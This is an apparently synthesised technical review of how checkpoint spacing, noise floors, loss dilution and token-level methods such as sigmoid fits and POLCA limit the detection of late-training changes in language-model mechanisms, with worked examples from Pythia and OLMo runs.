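# Checkpoint Spacing and Noise Floors in Detecting Late-Training Changes to a Model's Mechanisms

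## Checkpoints, loss curves and late changes in a mechanism

Late in training, a neural network can change how it computes something it already computes well. Researchers study such changes using checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, and the loss, which measures its prediction error. The checkpoints are often far apart, and the loss is an average over so much text that a change in one small skill may barely affect it. A loss curve can therefore look smooth whether the network's inner workings have settled or are still changing.

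### Steps and checkpoints

Language models train on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each training step, the model predicts the next token at every position in a batch of text, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a suite of sixteen models built for research on training. Each step in that suite covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and a full run takes about 143,000 steps.

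A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one training step. Anyone who has it can run the model as it was at that step on any text, and can disable its internal parts one at a time. For the steps between checkpoints, the only information is what the training log recorded. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints: one before training starts, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps to the end.

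Checkpoint spacing, the number of steps between neighbouring checkpoints, varies widely between runs. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops the open OLMo models, saves a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026). *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives a spacing of roughly 4 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which is about 1,000 steps at that model's batch size. For Apertus-8B, another open model, the spacing is about 210 billion tokens, or about fifty times the Olmo 3 spacing.

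The spacing of the checkpoints actually analysed matters most. The same work on persona vectors uses 17 of the Olmo 3 checkpoints, most of them deliberately chosen from early in training, where the most movement was expected. Two neighbouring checkpoints in its sample are at 3.0 and 5.9 trillion tokens, nearly 700,000 steps apart. Sampling mostly early checkpoints is sensible for studying when something first emerges, but it would be a poor choice for studying a late event.

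### The loss, in nats

If a model assigns probability $p$ to the token that comes next, the loss at that position is $-\ln p$, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Lowering the loss by 1 nat multiplies $p$ by $e$, or about 2.7.

A reported loss is the average of this quantity over many positions. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, evaluated the 160-million-parameter Pythia model on a fixed sample from its training corpus. The mean loss fell from 3.734 nats at step 1,000 to 2.677 at step 10,000, so the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave the correct token rose from about 1 in 42 to about 1 in 15.

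Training loss is the average next-token prediction error on the batch that the optimiser is working on. It needs no extra computation and exists for every step. But each step uses new text, some of it harder to predict than the rest, so the curve jitters, and most published plots smooth it. Held-out loss is the same average on a fixed set of text kept out of training. Using the same text each time removes that source of jitter, and keeping it out of training prevents memorised passages from lowering the loss. Once a run is over, however, a researcher can compute a new held-out loss only at steps where a checkpoint exists.

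Both curves fall steeply at first and then slowly for a long time. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reports an abrupt slowdown early in training, after which the loss follows a second, flatter straight line on log-log axes. Late training happens on that flatter line, so any small event there has to stand out against a slow decline already under way.

### Learning-rate schedules

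The learning rate scales each update to the weights. Nearly every run begins with a short warmup, during which the rate rises from zero to a peak. The simplest schedule then holds it constant.

Cosine decay lowers it along half a cosine wave. In the form that *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives, the rate at step $t$ is

$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha_{\max}-\alpha_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi\,(t-T_{\text{warmup}})}{T-T_{\text{warmup}}}\right),$$

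where $T$ is the total number of steps and $T_{\text{warmup}}$ the length of the warmup. If the minimum is zero, the rate stands at half its peak midway through the decay and at about 2.4% of the peak when nine tenths of the decay is over. The formula needs $T$, so the developer has to fix the length of the run in advance. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) names this as the reason why a third schedule, warmup-stable-decay, emerged.

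Warmup-stable-decay keeps the learning rate at its peak for most of the run, the stable phase, and then quickly lowers it towards zero, which is called decay, annealing or cooldown. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, puts the warmup at 1–5% of the steps and the decay at the last 10–20%. Since the stable phase has no built-in end, a developer can anneal from any point in it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) does this with a 1-billion-parameter model, taking a stable-phase checkpoint every 5,000 to 10,000 steps and annealing each one separately. The same training step can then have both an annealed and an unannealed model, and their losses are not comparable.

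Large runs often combine learning-rate schedules. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained with 2,000 steps of warmup, a modified cosine decay and then, in a second stage on different data, a linear decay to zero. This complicates the search for late changes, because annealing at the end of training lowers the loss by itself.

### First appearance and later refinement

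A mechanism is the set of parts inside a model that jointly produce some behaviour, and how they produce it. Interpretability researchers also use the term circuit, which *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) describes as the subnetwork of components responsible for a particular task ability. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, these components are mostly attention heads and neurons. Attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another. Neurons are hidden units in the layers between attention layers, and they transform the information at a single position.

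A sentence that opens "The key to the cabinet" should continue with "is", not "are". To predict this, the model has to detect that "key" is singular, carry that information past "cabinet" to the point of prediction, and favour the singular verb. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) traced most of this computation in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to ten neurons at the subject, one attention head that carries the information, and eight neurons at the point of prediction. Researchers test such a claim with causal interventions. Replacing the activity of these parts with its average should mostly remove the preference for the right verb, and pasting in their activity from a sentence about "keys" should shift the preference towards "are".

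Some mechanisms visibly change the loss curve when they first appear. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head raises the probability of B after the next A. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that in models with more than one layer these heads form abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the training loss shows a visible bump, and the benefit of long context, measured as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, jumps from under 0.15 nats to roughly 0.4. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, report that in BERT, an older language model, heads that track grammatical relations also appear during a steep fall in the loss.

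A mechanism refinement is a change in how a model computes something it can already do. Verb agreement is again an example. The same Pythia model chose the right verb in 99.0% of test pairs at step 2,000 of 143,000 and in 94.8% at the end, so it was not getting better at the task. Between those steps, the role of carrying the subject's grammatical number moved from two heads in the last layer to a different head two layers earlier, and the circuit came to rely on fewer neurons.

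A refinement to a mechanism is much less likely to show in the loss than the mechanism's first appearance. A new ability makes some tokens easier to predict, often many at once, while a new route to the same answer may make them only slightly easier to predict, or no easier at all. This applies even to the conspicuous case. Olsson and colleagues note that their context score stays near 0.4 nats for the rest of training, but that the mechanisms behind it could still be changing.

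### Four explanations of a missing signal

Suppose that a researcher examines the late part of a loss curve and finds it smooth. Did nothing change inside?

A smooth loss curve alone is weak evidence that no sharp changes occurred. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, point out that many sharp changes average out to a smooth curve if they happen at different times, and that the more changes there are, the harder each one is to see. The resulting curve looks the same as one produced by steady improvement.

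A hypothetical training run saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, as Pythia does. Late in the run, a refinement to a mechanism lowers the loss by an assumed 0.5 nats on 0.1% of tokens and doesn't change it on the rest. Those tokens form a token group, a set of positions in context whose losses a researcher tracks together. Within the group, this drop would raise a correct token's probability from 0.30 to 0.49, but the average loss over all tokens would fall by only 0.0005 nats.

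If the researcher in this invented case sees nothing, there are four possible explanations.

1. Nothing changed. The model at the later checkpoint does the job in the same way as the model at the earlier one. In the invented run this is false, but the researcher has no way of knowing that from the curve.

2. The change fell between checkpoints. How much this matters depends on whether the change lasted. A lasting change still leaves a difference between the checkpoint before it and the checkpoint after it; what disappears is its transition width, the number of steps over which it took place, so that an abrupt switch and a gradual drift look alike. A transient event, which reverses, can vanish from the record altogether. *Copying Before Suppression* documents one, although early in training. The task is to finish a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the bag to" with the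 other person's name. Accuracy drops below chance and recovers between steps 1,000 and 10,000, while the loss on general text falls at every checkpoint measured. Somebody with only the first and last of those checkpoints would miss the dip.

3. The change did affect the loss, but its effect was below the noise floor, or a larger movement hid it. The noise floor is the variation that a measurement shows when nothing of interest has changed; it comes partly from testing on a limited amount of text and partly from random movement of the weights. Larger movements include annealing, a change of training data and the sudden rises known as loss spikes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) offers a case where this would be a real worry. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, disabling the circuit for the same name-completion task did heavy damage throughout the main stage of training and far less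 after the final one. The final stage brought in both a falling learning rate and new data, so a drop in the loss at that point would say little about the circuit.

4. The change was a loss-neutral refinement, one that leaves the loss unchanged on the text examined. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, reports a likely example, in which the loss at certain grammatical positions was flat after the first 4% of training while the neurons serving them kept changing to the end.

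More than one of these can be true of the same run, because a model has many mechanisms. One may stay the same while another drifts without affecting the loss.

Better sampling helps with the second and third explanations. Closer checkpoints reveal shorter events, but not events much shorter than the new spacing. More test text and repeated measurements around the same point in training lower the noise floor but don't bring it to zero. A careful null result from the loss can therefore show, at most, that no change both moved the loss by more than a stated amount and lasted for more than a stated number of steps. In the invented run, a researcher who can detect nothing smaller than 0.005 nats would miss the effect that occurred, which was a tenth of that size.

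A loss-neutral refinement has no effect on the loss by definition, so measuring the loss at more checkpoints or on more text of the same kind will not reveal it. Different text can help, because a refinement may be neutral on ordinary prose but change the loss on some rare construction. If the loss is unchanged on every text researchers try, the loss curves are the same as if nothing had changed, and only a measurement inside the model can show whether the mechanism changed.

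## How large a loss signal a refinement should leave

Before searching a loss curve for a mechanism refinement, a researcher should work out how much the refinement would change the overall loss. In the simplest case, this depends on the share of tokens the refinement affects and how much the loss on those tokens changes.

### The dilution formula

Suppose the held-out text has $N$ token positions and a refinement affects $n$ of them. Let $\Delta\ell_i$ be the change in loss at position $i$ between two checkpoints. The average loss then changes by

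$$\Delta L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Delta\ell_i = f\,\delta + (1-f)\,\delta_{\text{rest}},$$

where $f = n/N$ is the affected share, $\delta$ is the mean change within the affected token group, and $\delta_{\text{rest}}$ is the mean change everywhere else. If the rest of the text stays as it was, this reduces to $\Delta L = f\,\delta$.

For the invented run, $f = 0.001$ and $\delta = -0.5$ nats, which gives the fall of 0.0005 nats mentioned earlier.

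The formula can also be used to find the smallest refinement a researcher could detect. If the smallest detectable drop in average loss is 0.005 nats, a drop of 0.5 nats per affected token is detectable only if it affects at least 1% of tokens. If it affects only 0.1% of them, the drop must be at least 5 nats per token. Because the loss can't go below zero, a drop that large is possible only where the model initially gave the correct token a probability under 1%.

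This limit matters especially for refinements, which by definition concern things the model can already do. If a model gives the correct verb a probability of 0.95, its loss there is 0.051 nats, and even a perfect mechanism could remove no more than that. If such verbs make up 0.1% of tokens, the average loss would fall by at most 0.00005 nats. The 0.5 nats assumed in the invented run is therefore generous.

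Meanwhile the loss on the rest of the text keeps falling. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* fits a flatter line to the late training of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, with the loss roughly proportional to the step number raised to the power −0.034. On that fit, the loss is about 2.56 nats at step 100,000 and falls by about 0.0009 nats over the next 1,000 steps, nearly twice the signal in the invented run. Even with perfect measurement, a fall of 0.0005 nats between neighbouring checkpoints would by itself be weak evidence of a refinement.

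Averaging the loss over different tokens helps far more than examining the same loss curve more closely. If the researcher averages over only the tokens the refinement affects, the signal is the full 0.5 nats. If she can only find text in which those tokens make up 5% of positions, the signal is 0.025 nats. But she often doesn't know which tokens the refinement affects.

### Gains that cancel losses

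When a change in the model affects several token groups, the change in average loss is the sum of their contributions, $\Delta L = \sum_g f_g\,\delta_g$, and terms with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose the refinement in the invented run also raised the loss by 0.1 nats on another 0.5% of tokens. The two contributions would be −0.0005 and +0.0005 nats, so the refinement would be loss-neutral on the text as a whole even though it changed the loss in both groups.

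*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* measured how much of this cancellation goes on in models of 14 million to 472 million parameters. It uses two quantities. $M$ is the average size of the change per token, ignoring its sign, and $D$ is the proportion of that movement that cancels out:

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\Delta\ell_i|, \qquad D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i |\Delta\ell_i|}, \qquad |\Delta L| = M\,(1-D).$$

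Every comparison is between step $t$ and step $2t$. During the early slowdown of the loss, at around step 5,000, $M$ fell only from 0.75 to 0.5, while $D$ rose from 0.5 to 0.95. The change in the average loss, $M(1-D)$, therefore shrank from 0.375 to 0.025 nats, and cancellation accounts for a factor of ten of that fifteenfold reduction. $D$ then stayed close to its maximum. If every token's loss changed by the same absolute amount, a $D$ of 0.95 would mean that 52.5% of tokens improved and 47.5% got worse.

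Random jitter in single tokens also raises $D$, so we shouldn't read all of this as one skill improving at another's expense. $D$ is lower when the two steps compared are further apart, as we would expect if some of it is jitter. The case for real trade-offs depends on a separate measurement, which showed that the gradients from different tokens increasingly pull the weights in opposite directions.

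The size of $M$ matters just as much in the search for a refinement. The typical token's loss rose or fell by half a nat over a doubling of training. A 0.5-nat drop is therefore unremarkable on one token, but it would be notable across a whole group of related tokens.

### Fitting a sigmoid to each token

To find such groups, a researcher can follow tokens one at a time and record when the loss on each one fell. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, did this for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens of mixed Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. After warmup the learning rate stayed constant, so annealing played no part. They tracked the loss at fixed positions in held-out text across checkpoints and fitted each token's losses with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that here runs from one plateau to another:

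$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\left[1-\sigma\big(\lambda_i(t-\tau_i)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The centre $\tau_i$, which Wang and colleagues call the token's learning time, is the step at which half the drop has happened. The height $\Delta_i$ is the total drop, with a median of 0.815 nats. The loss on the final plateau is $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$, and the sharpness $\lambda_i$ sets how abrupt the drop is. The fit also allows negative heights, for tokens whose loss rises.

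Sharpness converts directly into a transition width. A sigmoid has completed 10% of its change where $\sigma(z)=0.1$, at $z=-\ln 9$, and 90% where $z=+\ln 9$. The distance between those points, in steps, is

$$w_{10\text{–}90} = \frac{2\ln 9}{\lambda} \approx \frac{4.4}{\lambda}.$$

If the drop in the invented run had a sharpness of 0.01 per step, it would take about 440 steps and could fit entirely between two checkpoints. With a sharpness of 0.001, it would take 4,400 steps, and four or five checkpoints would fall within it.

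A token lowers the average loss mainly while it is near the centre of its own drop, so the slope of the average curve depends on how many tokens are in the middle of their drops. A few overlapping drops are enough to hide the individual ones. In a long series of identical, evenly spaced sigmoid drops, the slope of the total swings by about 20% around its mean if each drop begins one 10–90% width after the last. At half that spacing, the swing is under 0.5% and the total looks like a straight line. Real drops differ in height and timing, but a model learning thousands of things has far more of them to overlap.

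Wang and colleagues find that models learn most tokens early in training and progressively fewer later. Models learn rare tokens later than common ones, and tokens that need long context to predict later still. If that holds generally, a late drop in loss tends to affect a small share of the text, which is the unfavourable case in the dilution formula.

### What a sigmoid fit leaves open

A sigmoid assumes one dominant transition, and a fitting program will return a centre whether or not there was one.

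If a token's loss only jitters around a constant, a least-squares fit will match the chance difference between earlier and later checkpoints that it can fit best. The resulting height is usually small, but the sharpness can be enormous, because a vertical step is often the best match to a chance jump. If the loss declines steadily throughout, the fit is a very wide sigmoid whose nearly straight middle follows the decline, so its centre doesn't mark an event. Before treating a fitted centre as a learning time, a researcher should check that the height clearly exceeds the token's usual jitter and that the width is much shorter than the record.

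Wang and colleagues describe the sigmoid as a simple way to extract the main event from noisy data, not as an exact law. They reject power laws for single-token losses based on inspecting example curves, and they report no rival curve fitted token by token. They also display fifty further examples, which they selected for high signal. Their strongest numerical check concerns the average loss. In four models of 19 million parameters each, the rate of decline reconstructed from the fits matched the measured rate with an $R^2$ between 0.955 and 0.988, where 1 is a perfect match. This supports the fits as a description of the average loss, but it is much weaker evidence that the loss on typical tokens drops abruptly, since wide sigmoids can also reproduce a gradual decline.

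A smooth total can also arise with no hidden steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, trained a one-layer toy model to reproduce distributions that put most of their probability on a few options. Learning in this model consists largely of scaling up its raw outputs by a growing factor $\beta$. Once $\beta$ is large, though still well below its target, the remaining loss is proportional to $1/\beta$ and the gradient to $1/\beta^2$. If $u$ is training time measured as accumulated learning rate, then

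$$\frac{d\beta}{du} \propto \beta^{-2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta \propto u^{1/3} \quad\Rightarrow\quad L \propto u^{-1/3}.$$

One gradual process produces this smooth power law. Liu and colleagues also found exponents close to one third in the Pythia models, after subtracting a constant from the loss. Those results concern average losses, so they don't rule out abrupt drops on single tokens, but they do mean we can't infer such drops from the smoothness of the average.

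Better evidence for abrupt changes comes from repeated runs. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen trained a 124-million-parameter model five times with different starting weights and data orders, saved 222 checkpoints of each run, and tracked the loss on a million tokens in context. They fitted the losses with generalised additive models, which are smooth curves with no fixed shape, because the loss on a single token sometimes has both peaks and dips that a sigmoid can't fit. Many tokens showed sudden rises or falls in loss, and these were surprisingly consistent across the five runs, which random jitter would not be. So sudden changes on single tokens seem to be real, but some tokens seem to have more than one.

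Wang and colleagues have released loss records for a million tokens, which allows a direct test. One could fit each record with a constant, a gradual decline, a sigmoid and a flexible curve, then compare how well they predict checkpoints left out of the fit. Running the same procedure on artificial records of pure noise or steady decline would show how often it detects a transition where none exists.

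### Splitting the loss by direction with POLCA

Another weakness of following single tokens is that one token can depend on several skills. In the sum 457 + 268, getting the tens digit right requires adding 5 and 6 and carrying a 1 from the units, so the loss on that digit reflects the learning of both skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues developed Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA) to separate them.

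POLCA treats the model's weights as the coordinates of a point that moves during training. It splits this movement into different directions and estimates how much the movement along each direction contributed to the change in loss on each token.

1. *Choosing directions.* At regular intervals during training, the method finds the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions it already has. Mathematically, this is the leading eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

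2. *Allocating loss changes.* For a token $x$, a direction $b$ and two neighbouring checkpoints with weights $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$, the allocated change is

$$\langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle+\tfrac{1}{2}\,c_t(x,b)\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle^2.$$

Here $\langle b,\cdot\rangle$ is the component of a quantity along $b$. The first term is the slope of the token's loss along $b$ times the distance moved. The second term corrects for the curvature $c_t$, which the method approximates from the curvature of the average loss.

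3. *Adding up over time.* The running total of these changes gives one curve per token and direction, the projected loss.

4. *Clustering.* For each direction separately, a clustering algorithm groups tokens whose projected losses follow similar curves and sets outliers aside. Tokens that move together along a direction may share a skill.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a 9-million-parameter model learning to add three-digit numbers, where they knew which output digits involved a carry. They used 50 directions and 5,000 output tokens. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well but not the carries. Tokens involving a carry made up 51.4% of the best cluster from the ordinary loss curves and 97.3% of the best POLCA cluster.

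They also counted clusters with a hidden breakthrough, meaning that the sharpest change in the curve came on average after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had flattened out. They found hidden breakthroughs in 35.5% of the POLCA clusters and none of the ordinary-loss clusters.

Some of the gap in carry detection may come from the number of attempts. POLCA produces a set of clusters for each of 50 directions and reports the best, while the ordinary loss gets one set. Random directions, with the same number of attempts, reached 90.2%. But the number of attempts doesn't explain the whole gap, because an older method that follows 50 individual weights reached only 79.2%. The choice of direction mattered much more for hidden breakthroughs, which appeared in only 3.1% of clusters along random directions. The random-direction control is valuable because the formula for locating a breakthrough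 returns a step for every curve, even one without a breakthrough.

The English experiment used a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with 12,600 held-out tokens and 30 directions. The researchers excluded four directions because the average projected loss along them rose. In 22 of the remaining 26, a simple grammatical pattern could describe at least one cluster, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along one direction, the projected loss of one cluster of noun phrases fell as that of a similar cluster rose. This is another example of cancellation between token groups, here within a single direction. The evidence is weaker than in arithmetic because nobody knows the true list of skills in English and the researchers refined the cluster labels by hand.

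POLCA could in principle reveal a change that leaves a token's total loss untouched, if movement along one direction lowers the loss and movement along another raises it. But its allocation formula is an approximation for small movements of the weights, so it needs closely spaced checkpoints. Kangaslahti and colleagues computed it at least every 20 steps in the arithmetic experiment and every 200 in the English one, whereas the invented run has a checkpoint only every 1,000. They name checkpoint frequency and the computation needed to find the directions as the two main obstacles to using POLCA on larger models.

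### Choosing token groups on separate data

Before clustering, POLCA discards every token whose projected loss rises along a given direction. On average, this removed 2,361 of the 5,000 tokens in arithmetic and 6,656 of the 12,600 in English. This filter is reasonable for discovering possible skills, but it ensures that every remaining curve ends lower than it began, even if the changes were pure chance.

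Any method that picks tokens by how much their loss fell can show an apparent improvement even when the model did not change. Suppose nothing changed between two checkpoints, and each token's measured loss difference is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.15 nats. Keeping the half of the tokens that fell most gives an average drop of 0.12 nats. Keeping the most extreme 0.1% gives an average drop of about 3.37 standard deviations, or 0.5 nats, which matches the invented refinement in both share of tokens and effect size.

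Selection exaggerates a real change in the same way. The chosen group contains tokens that truly improved, but it over-represents those whose measured improvement was also inflated by chance.

The remedy is to choose the group on one set of data and measure the effect on another. In the invented run, the researcher could divide the held-out documents into two halves. She looks through the first half for tokens whose loss fell and writes a rule describing what they have in common, for example "verbs separated from a singular subject by a plural noun". She then applies the rule to the second half and averages the change in loss over every token that fits, including those whose loss rose. If the original group arose only by chance in the choice of text, the expected drop in the second half is zero. She should split the data by document rather than by token, because neighbouring tokens share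 context and their losses tend to move together.

If random movement in the weights happened to make one checkpoint better at this construction, both halves of the text will show the improvement, so dividing the text doesn't rule out chance. To do that, the researcher can choose the group using one pair of checkpoints and test it on a different pair from before and after the suspected change, with no checkpoint in common.

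A second training run is a stricter test. Chang and colleagues found consistency across their five runs, which suggests that a group chosen in one run will often be meaningful in another. Late changes may transfer less well. When Wang and colleagues trained two models on different mixtures of the same synthetic arithmetic task, the orders in which the models learned individual examples correlated at 0.87, but they agreed less for examples learned late. If a late drop does not reappear at the same step in a second run, the original drop may have been chance, or the same change may have happened at a different time in the second run.

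Using separate data also doesn't remove the need to correct for the number of tests. A researcher who tests 200 rules on the second half should expect a few to succeed by luck.

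## Choosing checkpoint spacing for fast transitions

A researcher who has found the right token group can still miss a fast change in its loss. Whether she sees the change depends on how long it takes, how far apart the checkpoints are and, above all, whether it lasts.

### A change that lasts

Suppose the refinement in the invented run takes 200 steps and then stays. Every later checkpoint will show it, but the researcher knows only that the change fell between two neighbouring checkpoints, $D$ steps apart. If every moment in between is equally likely, her best guess is the midpoint, and her error lies anywhere from $-D/2$ to $D/2$ with equal probability. The standard deviation of that error is

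$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\int_{-D/2}^{D/2}x^2\,dx}=\frac{D}{\sqrt{12}}\approx 0.29\,D.$$

For the invented run this comes to 289 steps, and the worst case is 500. (Dates known only to an interval need special treatment in statistical tests, which a later section covers.)

The speed of the change is harder to determine. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and one has the old loss while the next has the new one, the change took at most that long, but it could have taken only five steps. A checkpoint lands inside a 200-step change only a fifth of the time, and it then gives a single intermediate value, which rules out an instantaneous jump but shows little else about the speed.

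### A change that reverses

Suppose instead that the invented refinement undoes itself, so that the loss on the affected tokens is lower for only $w = 200$ steps. A checkpoint catches the event only if one comes due within $w$ steps of its start. If the event is equally likely to start anywhere relative to the grid of checkpoints, then for $w<D$

$$P(\text{caught}) = \frac{w}{D} = \frac{200}{1{,}000} = 20\%.$$

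In the other 80% of cases, the checkpoints look the same as they would if nothing had happened.

More training runs help if the event's timing varies independently between them. The chance that at least one of $n$ runs catches it is then $1-(1-w/D)^n$, which for ten runs is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. But the timing may not be independent, as the consistency across Chang and colleagues' five runs suggests. If the event comes at the same step in every run and all ten runs save at the same steps, either all ten catch it or all ten miss it. Staggering the checkpoints reduces this risk without adding more of them. If ten runs each save every 1,000 steps, with each run's checkpoints shifted by 100 steps from the last, together they have a checkpoint every 100 steps. A 200-step event that came at the same point in all ten would then fall on a checkpoint in at least two.

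To be sure of catching an event in a single run, the researcher needs a closer grid. An event of width $w$ always contains at least $k$ checkpoints if

$$D \le \frac{w}{k}.$$

One checkpoint during the event is enough to notice it, and three give a rough idea of its shape. Getting three during a 200-step event requires saving a checkpoint about every 67 steps, which means fifteen times as many checkpoints as the invented run has.

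The width in these formulas should be the time during which the event is large enough to detect. Suppose the loss falls steadily and then rises steadily back to its starting level, taking 200 steps in total. If the researcher can detect only drops of at least half the full depth, the event is visible for 100 of those steps, and her chance of catching it at the original spacing is 10%.

### What the training log can fill in

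Between checkpoints, a researcher has only the training log. A loss spike usually shows up in it, but the log normally records only the average loss over each batch, and the hypothetical refinement lowers that average by just 0.0005 nats.

A developer who plans ahead can do better, because each training step computes the loss on every token anyway. She could log a separate average for each token group of interest, though she has to choose the groups before the run starts. In a batch the size of Pythia's, a group making up 0.1% of tokens has about 2,100 members. Assuming their losses vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 nats, the group average has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{2{,}100}$, or about 0.04 nats. A drop of 0.5 nats would then be obvious within a few steps.

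Old logs can also be missing, incomplete, or joined from several runs. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) looked for public training logs for seven Pythia models and found none for the two smallest. The log for the 410-million-parameter model joins two runs whose losses differ by up to 0.019 where they overlap, nearly forty times the signal in the invented run. The log for the 1-billion-parameter model joins three runs and lacks the first 2,000 steps.

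### The name-completion dip at two spacings

The temporary failure in *Copying Before Suppression* shows how much checkpoints 1,000 steps apart can resolve. In the paper's name-completion task, the model passes if it gives the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one, so guessing would score 50%.

In the released 160-million-parameter Pythia model, accuracy fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 and later rose to near 100%. At that step, the model gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%. The drop was not visible in the model's loss on general text, which kept falling, to 3.14 nats at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000.

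The dip is unlikely to be an accident of measurement. Picking the lowest point of a noisy curve exaggerates its depth, so Dahiya and Blondin also chose the low point with one set of names and tested it with another, and found the same checkpoint. They then examined nine more runs of the same model, each with a different random seed, data order or starting weights. All nine fell below chance, with lowest scores between 14.7% and 36.3%.

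The researchers attribute this to the model learning to copy names before it learns to suppress the repeated one. At step 2,000, the attention head that later does most of the suppressing directed 0.9% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name. That share was 85% at step 3,000 and 93% at the end of training. When the researchers replaced only that head's weights in the step-2,000 model with its final weights, accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%, so the missing suppression was part of the cause.

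The lasting change in the head's attention, for example, happened almost entirely between two neighbouring checkpoints, and the released files can't show whether it took 50 steps or the full 1,000. The head's direct effect on the repeated name's score grew mostly later, going from −0.03 at step 2,000 to −1.34 at step 3,000 and −6.22 at the end. Someone who measured only attention would think the refinement of this head was nearly over by step 3,000.

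The timing of the dip is also uncertain. If accuracy has a single trough and step 2,000 is the lowest checkpoint, the true low point could be anywhere between steps 1,000 and 3,000. To examine the dip more closely, Dahiya and Blondin retrained the model for 10,000 steps and released the result as *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* (2026). This run has a checkpoint every 10 steps up to step 100, every 50 up to step 3,000 and every 200 after that. Accuracy in this run was lowest at step 2,850.

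The retrained model is a different run with its own random seed, so the 850 steps between the two low points should not be read as the error of the coarser grid. Its loss on general text differed from the released model's by 0.287 nats at step 1,000, but by no more than 0.056 from step 2,000 onwards. The released model was also already recovering at step 3,000, only 150 steps after the retrained model's low point, so the two dips probably did happen at different times because of seed variation. The retrained run's dense checkpoints show such a dip in detail, but they can't fill in the steps missing from the released run.

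Both low points also fall in the first 3,000 of Pythia's 143,000 steps, soon after learning-rate warmup ends. Updates are smaller late in a decaying schedule, so changes might take more steps then, but this experiment gives no estimate of $w$ for a late refinement.

For scale, the 210 billion tokens between Apertus-8B checkpoints would be about 100,000 Pythia steps. At that spacing, a dip lasting 2,000 steps would have a 2% chance of falling on a checkpoint.

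### Separate changes that look simultaneous

Wide spacing can also make two changes look like one. If two abrupt, lasting changes happen $g$ steps apart, with $g<D$, the chance that no checkpoint falls between them is $1-g/D$. In the invented run, two changes 200 steps apart would have an 80% chance of looking like one.

Chen and colleagues ran into this problem in 2023 when they tested how well BERT could guess a hidden word from surrounding text of various lengths. In ordinary training, it improved suddenly at every length at once. When they trained the model with a penalty that suppressed its grammar-tracking heads, it improved at one length after another, starting with the longest. They point out that the improvements in ordinary training may only appear simultaneous because they came later, when the team was saving checkpoints less often. The contrast therefore may not reflect a difference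 in how the two models learned.

Checkpoint spacing also limited their attempt to confirm the main result in five public BERT runs. In their own runs, the grammar-tracking heads formed before grammatical ability appeared. In the public runs, both changes seem to have happened within the first 20,000 steps. The checkpoints were too sparse to time either change, so these runs were compatible with the claimed order but couldn't be used to test it.

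### Linear and logarithmic grids

Many studies space their checkpoints logarithmically, so that each gap is a fixed percentage longer than the last. This suits the start of training, when a model changes a lot in a few hundred steps. It is a poor way to look for late events, since the gaps are widest at the end. Here is how three grids of 154 checkpoints compare over 143,000 steps:

| Grid | Spacing near step 1,000 | Spacing near step 100,000 | Chance of catching a 200-step event near step 100,000 |
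|---|---|---|---|
| Even | about 935 | about 935 | 21% |
| Logarithmic | about 80 | about 8,000 | 2.5% |
| Pythia (logarithmic to step 512, then even) | 488 before, 1,000 after | 1,000 | 20% |

Pythia's mixed grid spends only eleven checkpoints on the first 512 steps and gives up almost nothing later.

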